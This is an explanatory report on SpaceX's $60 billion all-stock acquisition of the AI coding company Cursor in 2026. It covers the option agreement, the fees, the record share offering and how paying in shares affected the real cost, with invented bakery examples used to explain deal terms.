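# SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor: its rank among technology acquisitions, its financing and its price

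## The two companies and the terms needed to read the deal

SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk runs, completed its purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI software for programmers, on 14 August 2026. The companies had agreed to value Cursor at $60 billion, about twice what investors had valued it at nine months earlier, and SpaceX paid in newly issued shares.

### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor, a program software developers use to write and change code. Its makers started from a copy of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free editor, and built AI into it. A developer types a request in plain English, and the software reads the project's files, edits several of them and runs commands on the computer. In December 2025, Cursor had over a million daily users and 50,000 business customers, according to Contrary Research.

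Cursor is the trade name of Anysphere, Inc. Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger met as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They founded the company in 2022 and launched the editor in 2023. Truell is chief executive. Entrepreneur's *This AI Startup Just Made Its 4 Co-Founders Billionaires* estimated that each founder held a 4.5% stake in November 2025. Lunnemark was no longer chief technology officer by then.

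OpenAI's startup fund led Cursor's first outside investment, $8 million in 2023. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young private companies, later invested much more. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cursor Raises Funds at $29.3 Billion Valuation* (2025) reports that Cursor raised $2.3 billion in November 2025 in a round led by Accel and Coatue. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Cursor on that round, lists Accel, Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and DST as existing investors that put in more money, and Coatue, Nvidia and Google as new ones.

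Cursor is an AI application company, meaning that it sells a product built largely on AI models. When a customer asks the editor for a change, a large language model writes the code. For most of its life, Cursor paid to use models from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It could not afford to train a leading model from scratch. SpaceX argues in the prospectus for its share offering, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that only operators with very large clusters of chips and a great deal of electricity can train cutting-edge models. SpaceX sells computing power and has an interest in that view, but its own spending supports it. Its AI business spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, more than five times what Cursor raised in the November round.

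Those suppliers also compete for Cursor's customers with their own coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A lab that sells a coding tool bears only the cost of running its model, while Cursor had to pay the lab's selling price for the same model, then cover its other costs and make a profit. The lab could also stop selling the model to Cursor. Lazarus (2026) writes in *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition* that by early 2026 people in Silicon Valley thought Cursor was losing ground to Claude Code and Codex, although its revenue was still growing very fast.

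Cursor responded by training its own models. It had released one for coding, Composer, shortly before the November round, and its announcement of the round, reproduced in Windpress' *Cursor Secures $2.3 Billion Series D Financing at $29.3 Billion Valuation*, listed further model training as a use for the money. It was still unclear in June 2026 how far this could go. Franco Granda, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Lazarus that month that buying Cursor made sense for SpaceX almost regardless of whether Composer could ever seriously compete with the most advanced models. According to a one-line entry on Simplify, a jobs site, OpenAI ended Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026. That would show that relying on outside suppliers was a real risk, but the entry is weak evidence for such a large claim.

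### SpaceX in spring 2026

SpaceX had three businesses when it filed its prospectus. The oldest launches rockets. Each year since 2023, its reusable Falcon rockets have carried more than 80% of the mass launched to orbit worldwide, and SpaceX is developing a much larger rocket, Starship. The second business, Starlink, sells internet access through about 9,600 satellites and had 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026.

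The third, AI, came from Musk's other companies and had been part of SpaceX for only months. Musk bought the social network Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. In 2023 he founded xAI, which trains the Grok models and runs the Colossus data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. xAI took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026. Garfinkle and Oreskovic (2026), in *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up*, compare the sequence to a Russian doll.

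| SpaceX in 2025, $ million | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (rockets) | 4,086 | −657 | 3,832 |
| Connectivity (Starlink) | 11,387 | 4,423 | 4,178 |
| AI (xAI and X) | 3,201 | −6,355 | 12,727 |
| Whole company | 18,674 | −2,589 | 20,737 |

After interest, taxes and other items, the operating loss became a net loss of $4,937 million. The 2025 accounts include a business that SpaceX did not own that year. Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X, so accounting rules required SpaceX to restate its past results as though the three had already been combined. Rockets and Starlink alone made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025.

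The AI business was also using up cash quickly. In the first three months of 2026 it spent another $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings, and SpaceX as a whole made a net loss of $4.3 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025. The company's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion over the same period. The price of Cursor was almost four times SpaceX's cash at the end of March, so SpaceX could not have paid it in cash without first raising a great deal of money.

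Some relief came in May, when Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity in the Colossus data centers for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, compared with 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion for the whole AI business. Either side may end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months. The agreement made Anthropic, a supplier and competitor of Cursor, a very large customer of SpaceX. SpaceX's prospectus lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among its main competitors in AI, so the purchase would make Cursor the property of a rival of the labs it bought models from.

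SpaceX's two main kinds of share are Class A, which carry one vote each and which the public can buy under the ticker SPCX, and Class B, which carry ten votes each. Musk held about 85% of the votes before the offering, mostly through Class B shares, so he could decide any ordinary shareholder vote alone. Google had invested in Cursor, and Donald Harrison, Google's president of global partnerships and corporate development, had sat on SpaceX's board since 2015.

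### The financial terms

An invented example can illustrate most of the terms. Alder is a small chain of bakeries. Birch is a supermarket group with 94 million shares, which trade on a stock exchange at $10 each, so its market value is $940 million. Birch agrees to buy Alder for $60 million.

**Equity value and enterprise value.** The $60 million is Alder's equity value, the worth of all the ownership claims on the company. When a contract sets this figure, as the Cursor contract did, it is called an *implied* equity value, and it can include shares that employees are due to receive. Birch also gets Alder's $5 million in cash and takes on its $2 million debt, so the bakery business itself costs Birch $60 million plus $2 million minus $5 million, or $57 million. This is the enterprise value, which equals equity value plus debt minus cash.

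**Cash deals and all-stock deals.** In a cash deal, Birch pays Alder's owners $60 million, and they get no stake in Birch. In an all-stock deal, Birch creates 6 million new shares, worth $10 each, and gives them to Alder's owners. Birch keeps its cash, and Alder's owners become part-owners of Birch.

**A fixed number of shares or a fixed dollar value.** Months can pass between signing and completion, and Birch's share price will move in the meantime. The contract can set the payment at 6 million shares, whatever they turn out to be worth, or at $60 million worth of shares, however many that takes.

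| Birch's share price at completion | If the contract fixes 6 million shares | If the contract fixes $60 million | Share of Birch its old owners keep under the fixed $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | sellers get $48 million | Birch issues 7.5 million shares | 92.6% |
| $10 | sellers get $60 million | Birch issues 6 million shares | 94.0% |
| $12 | sellers get $72 million | Birch issues 5 million shares | 94.9% |

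If the deal fixes the number of shares, Alder's owners gain or lose as Birch's share price moves. If it fixes the dollar value, Alder's owners are protected until completion and Birch's existing shareholders take the risk, because Birch must issue more shares if its price falls. SpaceX and Cursor chose a fixed dollar value so, as Lazarus points out, a higher SpaceX price before completion meant fewer shares for Cursor's owners.

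The Cursor contract based the number of shares on a seven-day average price, which is the volume-weighted average closing price of Class A shares over the seven trading days before completion. "Volume-weighted" means that days with more trading count for more. If a million Birch shares change hands on a day that closes at $10, and three million on a day that closes at $12, the average for the two days is $11.50. Averaging reduces the effect of a single unusual day on the number of shares.

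**Dilution** is the fall in existing shareholders' percentage ownership when a company issues new shares. When Birch issues 6 million new shares, its total rises from 94 million to 100 million, so someone who owned 10% of Birch now owns 9.4%. Dilution doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. If Alder really is worth $60 million, the combined company is worth $1,000 million, and the old shareholders' 94% is worth $940 million, the same as before.

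Suppose Birch has overpaid and Alder is worth only $30 million. In a cash deal, Birch's shareholders lose the whole $30 million overpayment. In an all-stock deal, the combined company is worth $970 million and the old shareholders' part is worth $912 million, so they lose about $28 million. Alder's former owners bear the remaining $2 million through their new Birch shares. Paying in shares passes some of an overpayment back to the sellers, but very little when the buyer is much larger.

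If Birch is instead overvalued, and its shares are really worth $5 each, then Alder's owners have given up a $60 million business for a stake worth about $32 million. Judging an all-stock price therefore also requires judging the buyer's share price.

Percentages also depend on which shares are counted. SpaceX had about 12.5 billion Class A and Class B shares at the end of March 2026, counting its preferred shares as already converted. Employees held options and stock awards that could create about 620 million more. The fully diluted count, which includes these, is about 13.1 billion, so any new block of shares is a slightly smaller percentage of the company on that basis.

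**Annualized revenue** is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. Alder sold $3.5 million of bread over the past twelve months, including $500,000 in the latest month. Multiplying that month's sales by twelve gives annualized revenue of $6 million, though Alder has never sold that much in a year. (A quarter's sales are multiplied by four.) The choice of revenue figure changes the revenue multiple, which is a company's value divided by its revenue. At $60 million, Alder costs 10 times its annualized revenue and about 17 times its sales of the past year. Fast-growing companies tend to quote the annualized figure, although monthly sales can later fall.

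**Purchase option, lock-up and goodwill.** If Birch does not want to commit at once, it could obtain a purchase option, which is the right, but not the duty, to buy Alder for $60 million by some later date. Once the purchase is complete, a lock-up may forbid Alder's former owners to sell their new Birch shares for a time, say six months. If Birch's share price falls from $10 to $7 during the lock-up, their $60 million in shares shrinks to $42 million before they can sell any, so even a fixed dollar value protects sellers only until completion. Birch must also record the purchase in its accounts. Suppose Alder's ovens, brand, cash and other identifiable assets are worth $22 million, or $20 million after subtracting its $2 million debt. Birch records the other $40 million of the price as goodwill. If the bakeries later disappoint, Birch may have to write off some of that goodwill as a loss.

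### Cursor's balance sheet and enterprise value

Cursor was a private company and did not publish accounts, but SpaceX's prospectus disclosed some of its finances. According to the summary in *SpaceX's IPO filing is full of surprises* (Garfinkle, 2026), Cursor had total assets of $3.1 billion, including $2.7 billion in cash, and liabilities of about $550 million at 31 January 2026, the end of its fiscal year. The cash was only a little more than the $2.3 billion that investors had put in two and a half months before.

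Enterprise value needs the amount of debt, and Garfinkle does not say whether any of the $550 million was borrowed money. Liabilities also include unpaid bills and subscriptions that customers have paid for in advance, which are common at software companies and do not normally count as debt. The answer hardly changes the result:

- with no debt, $60 billion minus $2.7 billion gives $57.3 billion;
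- with all $550 million as debt, the figure is about $57.9 billion.

Cursor's enterprise value at the agreed price was therefore between $57 billion and $58 billion, within 5% of its equity value. The January cash figure was more than six months old when the purchase closed, and model training can use up cash quickly. But even if Cursor had spent all of that cash, its enterprise value would have been only about $60 billion.

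Cursor's assets minus its liabilities came to about $2.6 billion on its January balance sheet, and SpaceX agreed to pay more than twenty times that. Nearly all of the price was for things that barely appear on the balance sheet, such as Cursor's software, engineers and customers, and the sales SpaceX expected from them.

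## April 2026: the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion

SpaceX signed an option agreement with Cursor on 19 April 2026 and announced it in a post on X two days later. The agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' work together. Shortly after the announcement, the New York Times reported, citing two people, that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $50 billion. The newspaper then changed its story to describe an option, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*.

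### The two agreements and their fees

The post did not make clear whether the agreement was binding or whether other companies could still bid, as Granda (2026) pointed out in *SpaceX x Cursor*, a note PitchBook published two days later. SpaceX's later filings supply most of the missing terms.

SpaceX described two contracts in the 1 June version of its prospectus. Under the compute agreement, SpaceX would give Cursor capacity on its clusters of GPUs, the chips that AI developers use to train and run models. The companies would also work together to improve existing models, including Grok, and might jointly develop new ones. The option agreement let SpaceX buy Cursor at a fixed price of $60 billion. If the purchase closed after the share offering, SpaceX would pay in Class A shares.

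The $10 billion in the announcement was the sum of a $1.5 billion termination fee in the option agreement and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" in the compute agreement. SpaceX would owe both fees if it chose to end the option agreement. It would also owe both if Cursor ended that agreement because SpaceX had seriously breached it and failed to fix the breach after a warning, but not if Cursor simply changed its mind.

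The option ran until the end of 2026, The Next Web reported. SpaceX's post mentioned only two outcomes, buying Cursor or paying $10 billion, so SpaceX would presumably still have owed the $10 billion if it let the option expire.

SpaceX had to pay the fees in cash, unless they fell due before it completed its share offering, in which case it could pay in Class A shares. $10 billion was about 63% of the cash SpaceX held at the end of March, so the exception protected its cash until a successful offering brought in plenty to cover the fees. If the offering failed or was delayed, Cursor might have to accept shares that had no public market.

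The contracts divided the $10 billion into a $1.5 billion termination fee, or 2.5% of the purchase price, and $8.5 billion that was formally payment for services. SpaceX would owe both in the same circumstances, so the division did not change the cost of abandoning the purchase. News reports often called the whole $10 billion a breakup fee, and Granda called it the largest in history.

Granda's questions about rival bids and binding force have fairly clear answers in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), the report to the American securities regulator that contains the merger agreement of 16 June. The option was exclusive. Cursor also undertook to seek written consent to a sale from two groups of its owners:

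- holders of most of the votes attached to common shares that founders and other key holders still working for Cursor owned;
- holders of most of the votes attached to the investors' preferred shares.

A drag-along right in a January 2026 shareholder agreement allowed the two groups together to make the remaining owners join a sale. The merger agreement also refers to a schedule of disclosures by Cursor with the same date as the option, so the lawyers had apparently drafted much of the purchase contract by 19 April. Cursor had promised to sell and was already gathering its owners' support, though SpaceX had not promised to buy.

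### Why SpaceX did not buy at once

SpaceX had already filed confidentially for its share offering when it signed the Cursor agreement. In the week of the announcement, it was starting three days of meetings with Wall Street analysts to defend a $1.75 trillion valuation, Reuters reported. A $60 billion purchase then would have changed the company the analysts were assessing.

AI News (2026), reposting a TechCrunch report, gave two reasons for the delay. SpaceX wanted to avoid updating its confidential financial filings before the listing, and publicly traded shares would make the purchase easier to finance.

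The concern about filings comes from the rules on what a prospectus must contain. *There's No Time to Buy Cursor* (Levine, 2026) explains that investors expect audited accounts going back several years. American rules can also require audited accounts for a company that the issuer has bought or will probably buy, if the purchase is large enough compared with the issuer. Cursor's balance sheet for 30 April, which its owners later relied on in the merger agreement, was unaudited. Preparing audited accounts for Cursor could therefore have delayed a listing planned for June, though this is an inference, and SpaceX does not give this reason in its own account of the deal.

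An option was also an imperfect way around the rules, since a purchase can be probable before anyone has committed to it. Granda expected the uncertain timing to let SpaceX leave Cursor's details out of the prospectus, but Garfinkle reported that the version SpaceX filed in May included Cursor's total assets, cash and liabilities. The option may still have given SpaceX some time.

SpaceX had reasons to wait until its shares were listed. It did not have $60 billion in cash. Before the listing, its shares had no daily market price, so the two sides would have had to agree on what a share was worth, and Cursor's investors would have received shares they could not easily sell. Granda told Fortune (2026) in June that once the shares were trading, SpaceX could buy a company of this size without using cash, debt or the money from the offering. SpaceX could still make a large purchase with unlisted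 shares, as it had when it bought xAI, at a value of $250 billion, two months before the Cursor agreement. But Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, while Cursor had outside investors who could refuse.

Granda explained the option differently in April, as a trial in which Cursor would use Colossus to train a coding model that could rival Codex and Claude Code. If the model showed promise, SpaceX would buy the company. Otherwise, it would pay $10 billion without buying it. The Next Web also reported that the decision would depend partly on how the joint work progressed.

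SpaceX's wish to pay in listed shares explains the timing of the purchase better than a trial does. On 19 May, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that SpaceX expected to proceed 30 days after its shares began trading. That timetable depended on the listing, not on any test of a model. SpaceX then used the option by 16 June, less than two months after signing it, which left little time to train a leading model and judge it. By then Granda had changed position and thought the purchase made sense almost regardless of what became of Cursor's models.

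Cursor had reasons to accept the arrangement. It was negotiating to raise $2 billion from investors, but a person familiar with the matter told TechCrunch that the money would not have lasted until Cursor stopped burning cash. Cursor would probably have needed another large round. SpaceX's fees were five times as much, and Cursor's owners would not have to give up any shares for them.

Cursor was also short of computing power. "We've been bottlenecked by compute," it wrote in the blog post quoted in eWeek's *SpaceX Strikes Potential $60B Deal to Acquire AI Startup Cursor*, adding that it would use Colossus to make its models much more capable. Quartz (2026) reported that SpaceX said Colossus was equivalent in power to a million Nvidia H100 chips.

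Granda considered Cursor the clear winner, although while the option lasted, Cursor could not sell itself to anyone else and its price could not rise. If a breakthrough had made the company worth $80 billion in the autumn, SpaceX could still have bought it for $60 billion.

### The choice between buying and paying

Once the agreements were in force, buying Cursor was the better choice for SpaceX if Cursor was worth more than $50 billion to it, including any benefit to SpaceX's other businesses. At a value of exactly $50 billion, buying Cursor for $60 billion would lose SpaceX $10 billion, the same as paying the fees.

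| Cursor's value to SpaceX, $ billion | Result of buying | Result of paying the fees | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 | −10 | pay |
| 50 | −10 | −10 | no difference |
| 55 | −5 | −10 | buy |
| 60 | 0 | −10 | buy |
| 70 | +10 | −10 | buy |

If Cursor were worth $55 billion to SpaceX, SpaceX would lose $5 billion by buying it for $60 billion and $10 billion by not buying it. Its decision to buy in June is therefore evidence that it valued Cursor at more than $50 billion, but not necessarily at $60 billion.

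The April decision is more informative because SpaceX did not yet owe anyone a fee. By signing, it committed to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion. That makes sense only if SpaceX saw a good chance that Cursor would be worth well over $60 billion to it, or expected the joint work itself to be very valuable.

The $50 billion threshold equals the valuation in the funding round that Cursor was negotiating. Granda read the purchase price as that valuation plus a $10 billion premium. On this view, SpaceX only needed to believe that Cursor was worth as much to it as outside investors had been about to pay. The comparison is loose because the round never closed, and its $2 billion would have bought only about 4% of the company. Investors buying a small stake, often with the right to get their money back before other owners, would not necessarily pay the same price per share for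 the whole company.

If SpaceX paid the fees and left, it would still keep whatever it had learned from the joint work, such as improvements to Grok. If that was worth $5 billion, walking away would cost SpaceX a net $5 billion, and Cursor would have to be worth more than $55 billion to justify buying it.

SpaceX's share price matters more. After the offering, the fees were due in cash but the purchase price was due in shares. If SpaceX's managers thought the market was overvaluing those shares, they would regard the purchase as cheaper than $60 billion. Let k be the true worth of a SpaceX share as a fraction of its market price. The shares for Cursor then cost SpaceX about 60k, and buying is better when V is greater than 60k − 10. If the shares were really worth 80% of their market price, the threshold falls to $38 billion. If they were worth 120%, it rises to $62 billion. (This ignores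 the small part of any gain or loss that Cursor's former owners would share as new SpaceX shareholders.)

Shortly before the offering, Tully (2026) warned in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing* that SpaceX seemed ready to make purchases with shares that might be vastly overvalued. If the shares were vastly overvalued, the threshold was well below $50 billion, and SpaceX's decision to buy is weaker evidence of Cursor's value. Tully also thought the purchase highly likely because cancelling would cost $10 billion. The fees did make the purchase more likely, but they did not guarantee it. If Cursor's value to SpaceX had fallen to $40 billion and SpaceX's shares had been fairly priced, SpaceX would have saved $10 billion by paying the fees instead of buying Cursor.

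SpaceX could still owe the $10 billion after it exercised the option. The merger agreement signed on 16 June included a termination fee of that size, according to RTTNews (2026), and Stocktwits' *SPCX Cracks A $60B Deal Within Days Of Nasdaq Debut* reported that SpaceX would have to pay it if the deal ended. Since the total was the same as in April, the companies probably carried over the two earlier fees without adding a third.

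The merger agreement also has provisions on "Termination Shares", which suggests that its drafters had allowed for a payment in shares. They may have written this part in April, when SpaceX was still unlisted. Another section covers specific performance, in which a court orders a party to carry out a contract, so after signing, SpaceX may no longer have been free to pay the $10 billion instead of buying Cursor. The fees mattered until the deal closed in August, because after that any money SpaceX owed Cursor would have gone to a company it owned.

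### SpaceX's reasons and PitchBook's objections

In the prospectus, SpaceX presented Cursor as a way to bring computing power, AI models and applications together in one company. Its most detailed argument was about data, as it expected Cursor's records of developers' requests, revisions and design decisions to improve Grok. Programming produces unusually good material for training AI because a computer can run code and check whether it works. Developers provide further evidence when they accept a suggestion, correct it or ask again.

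SpaceX also wanted Cursor's customers. Developers who already worked in the editor all day could use SpaceX's models there without adopting a new product. Heavy use of AI for coding would also create steady demand for SpaceX's computing capacity. This demand was less urgently needed by June, when Anthropic had agreed to rent a large part of that capacity. But Anthropic could end its contract early, and a coding business that SpaceX owned would be a more dependable user.

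SpaceX's existing compute agreement could also provide most of these benefits. The case for spending another $50 billion therefore depends on what ownership adds. As the owner, SpaceX could keep Cursor's data and engineers for good, stop a rival from buying the company, and take the profits if the product succeeded.

Granda saw the deal above all as an admission that xAI was far behind the other frontier labs. If xAI's models had been competitive, SpaceX would not have needed to pay an outside team $10 billion or more to train coding models on SpaceX's machines. Several of xAI's founders had left, and the company had not produced a leading model despite having the posts on X and huge data centers. Martin Peers drew much the same conclusion in The Information, and noted that Musk had admitted a month earlier that xAI was not "built right first time around" and had to be rebuilt.

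In the prospectus, by contrast, SpaceX ranked Grok among the fastest-improving models compared with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and argued that computing infrastructure would matter more than models in deciding which AI companies succeeded. Neither point really answers Granda, since a model can improve quickly and still be behind. Cursor explained that it had the product but lacked the computing power. That is compatible with Granda's view, because SpaceX had the computing power and, by Musk's own account, an AI company that needed rebuilding. Musk's remark makes it hard to dismiss the purchase as a sign that SpaceX's models were poor, though buying a popular application does not prove this by itself.

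Granda also objected to the cost. SpaceX had taken on xAI's heavy spending and debts in February and was now committing at least $10 billion more, which it might have spent on Starship or Starlink. Granda valued SpaceX's core operations at around $1.5 trillion, against a rumored $2 trillion for the whole company in the offering, and attributed the difference mainly to hopes for AI.

SpaceX answered by pointing to the size of the market. It estimated that its businesses could compete for $28.5 trillion of annual sales, including $26.5 trillion in AI. But $22.7 trillion of the AI figure is an outside estimate of the entire digital economy in 2026, including cloud services and internet connections, so it is almost no help in estimating how much SpaceX could earn from Cursor.

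The objection most relevant to Cursor's value concerned its neutrality between models. Customers could choose whichever model best suited a task, which Granda regarded as Cursor's strongest protection against competitors. SpaceX would presumably steer the editor towards Grok, which might drive away the users it was paying for. Granda added that it was too early to know.

SpaceX's stated plans support the concern, since it hoped to build its own models more directly into developers' work. Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote on X that the partnership would scale up the Composer model and help Cursor build "the best place to code with AI". That statement does not commit Cursor to offering other companies' models, though it can be read as a promise of a better editor. SpaceX had a financial reason to keep offering them, because its $60 billion purchase would be worth less if customers left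 over a forced switch to Grok. But it could not guarantee that choice on its own, because rival labs would have to keep supplying Cursor.

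## June 2026: the record share offering and the decision to buy

SpaceX priced its share offering on 11 June 2026, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. It signed the contract to buy Cursor on 16 June, the third day of trading. By then the share price had risen so fast that some commentators treated the purchase as nearly free.

### The offering

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 Class A shares at $135 each, for $75 billion. Renaissance Capital (2026) called this by far the largest offering ever and put the previous record, Saudi Aramco's in 2019, at $25.6 billion. WNYC's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* gives $29.4 billion for Aramco, a figure that includes extra shares Aramco's banks took up after the main sale. SpaceX's banks also took up extra shares, and its offering was nearly three times the size of Aramco's whether such shares are counted for both companies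 or for neither.

SpaceX gave its underwriters, the banks that sold its new shares to investors, 30 days to buy up to 83,333,333 more shares at $135. Underwriters usually sell such extra shares at the start, before they own them. If the price then falls, they buy the shares they owe on the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy them from the company at the offer price. SpaceX's price rose, and the underwriters bought the full amount. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) reports a final total of 638,888,888 shares.

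At $135 each, those shares come to $86.25 billion, the source of the "$86.2 billion" in some reports. Others give $85.7 billion, and the gap is fees and expenses:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| 638,888,888 shares at $135 | 86,250 |
| Underwriters' fee | −500 |
| Other expenses of the offering (estimate) | about −50 |
| Received by SpaceX | about 85,700 |

The underwriters' fee was $0.90 on each of the first 555,555,555 shares, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blog post that copies the terms from the final prospectus. The underwriters earned nothing on the extra shares. SpaceX called the $85.7 billion "gross" proceeds when the offering closed and "net" proceeds in its second-quarter results. The arithmetic shows that "net" is right.

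The shares opened at $150 on Friday, 12 June, and closed at $160.95, 19.2% above the offer price, as Morningstar's *SpaceX jumps 19% in debut, but hurdles lie ahead* reports. On Monday they rose another 20% to close at $192.46. That rise added $412 billion to SpaceX's market value and took it above $2.5 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Surges for 2nd Day to Add $412 Billion in Value (Correct)* (2026). The public had bought only about 5% of SpaceX's shares, so trading in that small portion determined the company's entire market value.

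### The signing

SpaceX announced its agreement to buy Cursor on Tuesday morning. *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion* (CBS News, 2026) reported the deal before the market opened, so SpaceX's latest closing share price at the time was $192.46. The contract turned the April option into a binding purchase. A SpaceX subsidiary called X67 Inc. would merge into Cursor, leaving Cursor wholly owned by SpaceX. SpaceX expected to complete the purchase between July and September if regulators approved, according to *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026).

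SpaceX did not have to decide so soon, because its option ran until the end of the year. But it had some results of the joint work to judge, because Grok 4.5, which it released in July, had been trained alongside Cursor. The high share price was another reason to hurry, because the payment was fixed in dollars. SpaceX would have to issue 444 million shares at the offer price, about 3.3% of the enlarged company, but only 312 million, or 2.3%, at $192.46. Signing could not lock in the June price, but signing early brought completion closer.

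### What the offering and the bonds paid for

In its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, SpaceX said it planned to use the offering money to build more AI data centers, improve its rockets and launch sites, and expand its satellite networks. Anything left over was for general corporate purposes. Cursor is not on the list. That alone is weak evidence that the money wasn't meant for the purchase, because SpaceX kept the right to change how it used the money. However, the contract with Cursor's owners called for payment in new Class A shares.

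SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds that month, in five parts that mature between 2031 and 2056. The average interest rate was 5.855%, so the interest costs about $1.5 billion a year. SpaceX (2026) announced it would use the money to repay a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company plans to replace with longer borrowing. The rest would go to fees and general corporate purposes. SpaceX had taken out the loan in March to refinance older debts, according to The DESK's *SpaceX seeks bridge loan relief with mega bond issuance*, so the loan predated the April agreement with Cursor.

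The accounts for the end of June fit this description. SpaceX had more than $29 billion of long-term debt at the end of March. If it had added $25 billion of bonds and kept the bridge loan, it would have owed at least $54 billion, but its debt and finance leases at the end of June came to $39.4 billion. It still held $100 billion in cash and marketable securities, two weeks after agreeing to buy Cursor.

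Paying $60 billion in cash for Cursor would have left SpaceX with $40 billion of its $100 billion, and the company was spending quickly. SpaceX (2026) reported capital spending of $18.4 billion for the second quarter, including $15.8 billion on AI, which was more than it had spent on AI equipment and buildings in all of 2025. Its operations brought in only about $2.4 billion of cash over the same three months, leaving a gap of $16 billion. At that rate, $100 billion would last a little over six quarters, and $40 billion would last two and a half.

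Analysts expected the gap to widen. Morgan Stanley forecast capital spending of $300 billion a year by 2031, according to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026). The bank expected SpaceX to need about $84 billion a year from outside investors and lenders between 2027 and 2034, or more than $670 billion in total. Goldman Sachs expected SpaceX to borrow about $270 billion by 2030. Both banks earn fees when companies raise money, so they had an interest in forecasting large needs, but SpaceX's second-quarter spending makes such needs plausible.

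SpaceX also wanted to keep an investment-grade credit rating, which lowers the interest that lenders demand. Spending most of its cash on a software company would have made that harder just before a $25 billion bond sale. The share offering indirectly helped SpaceX buy Cursor. It gave the shares a market price and covered data center spending for a while, so SpaceX could use new shares for the purchase.

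### The case for shares as a currency

On the day of the signing, Lazarus wrote in Fortune that, in theory, the purchase had cost Musk "almost nothing". SpaceX's market value had risen by roughly $740 billion since the offering, and $60 billion was less than a tenth of that. With about 13.2 billion shares, SpaceX needed a rise of only $4.56 in its share price to add $60 billion to its market value, and the first trade, at $150, was already $15 above the offer price.

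Granda, the PitchBook analyst, told Lazarus that the offering had given SpaceX "a premium currency", and that the deal felt cheaper as its shares rose. He also saw a defensive motive, since paying in highly valued shares was an easy way to keep rivals from owning Cursor, one of the fastest-growing companies in business AI. Lazarus added that SpaceX had a temporary advantage in buying companies because OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to list their shares but were still private.

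Granda also argued that Musk's voting control, which stood at 82.3% after the offering, let SpaceX move faster than any normal company of its size. Issuing 312 million Class A shares to pay for Cursor would reduce his share of the votes only to 81.9%, whereas a founder with a bare majority would have to be more careful about paying in shares.

Control probably explains less of the speed than Granda suggests. Nasdaq generally requires a buyer's shareholders to vote only when the buyer pays with new shares equal to at least 20% of its existing shares. The Cursor purchase was far below that threshold, so most companies worth $2.5 trillion could have made it without a vote. But their boards would have been more independent. Class B shareholders elect most of SpaceX's directors, and the company is exempt from Nasdaq's rule that a majority of directors be independent. Its bylaws also send certain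 shareholder claims to arbitration, which makes it harder to challenge a purchase in court afterwards. The April option had also set the price in advance, so there was little left to negotiate.

### Why the price rise did not pay for Cursor

If SpaceX's future profits justified a price of $192.46, each new share would give Cursor's owners a claim on those profits worth that much. SpaceX would hand over fewer shares than at $135, but their total value would still be $60 billion. It would also give up about $60 billion in cash that it could have raised by selling the same 312 million shares to other investors, if the market could have absorbed them at that price.

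SpaceX's shareholders would have had the $740 billion gain without the Cursor purchase. The purchase still cost them $60 billion, even if the gain made that easier to bear.

Musk had the most to lose because he held about 6.07 billion shares, or 46% of the company. Roughly 1.3 billion of these are restricted shares that he keeps only if SpaceX meets distant targets, including, for some of the shares, a city of a million people on Mars. If SpaceX was fairly priced and Cursor turned out to be worthless, the same $2.5 trillion would be divided among 312 million more shares, making each worth about $4.45 less and Musk's stake worth $27 billion less. If Cursor was worth the full $60 billion, he would lose nothing, but only because SpaceX had received equal value for the new shares.

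So "almost nothing" is true of cash and nearly true of votes. But if the market price was right, it is false of the value that Musk and the other shareholders gave up.

### How overpriced shares make a purchase cheaper

The result changes if the market overvalued SpaceX, because the shares SpaceX gave up were then worth less than $60 billion. Morningstar's *SpaceX*, a research note on the Cursor announcement, put the fair value of a SpaceX share at $62. By that estimate, shares with a market value of $60 billion were worth about $19 billion.

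The existing owners then gain if Cursor is worth more than $19 billion. The table shows the effect of several possible values for Cursor, assuming that the true value of a SpaceX share was $62 before the purchase.

| True value of Cursor, $ billion | True value of a SpaceX share after the purchase, $ | True value of the shares Cursor's owners receive, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.31 | 19.1 |
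| 19.3 | 62.00 | 19.3 |
| 40 | 63.53 | 19.8 |
| 60 | 65.02 | 20.3 |

If Cursor is really worth $40 billion, its owners are exchanging it for shares worth $19.8 billion, and SpaceX's existing shareholders gain the $20.2 billion difference. Cursor's owners bear that loss unless they sell their SpaceX shares before the price falls, in which case the buyers bear it.

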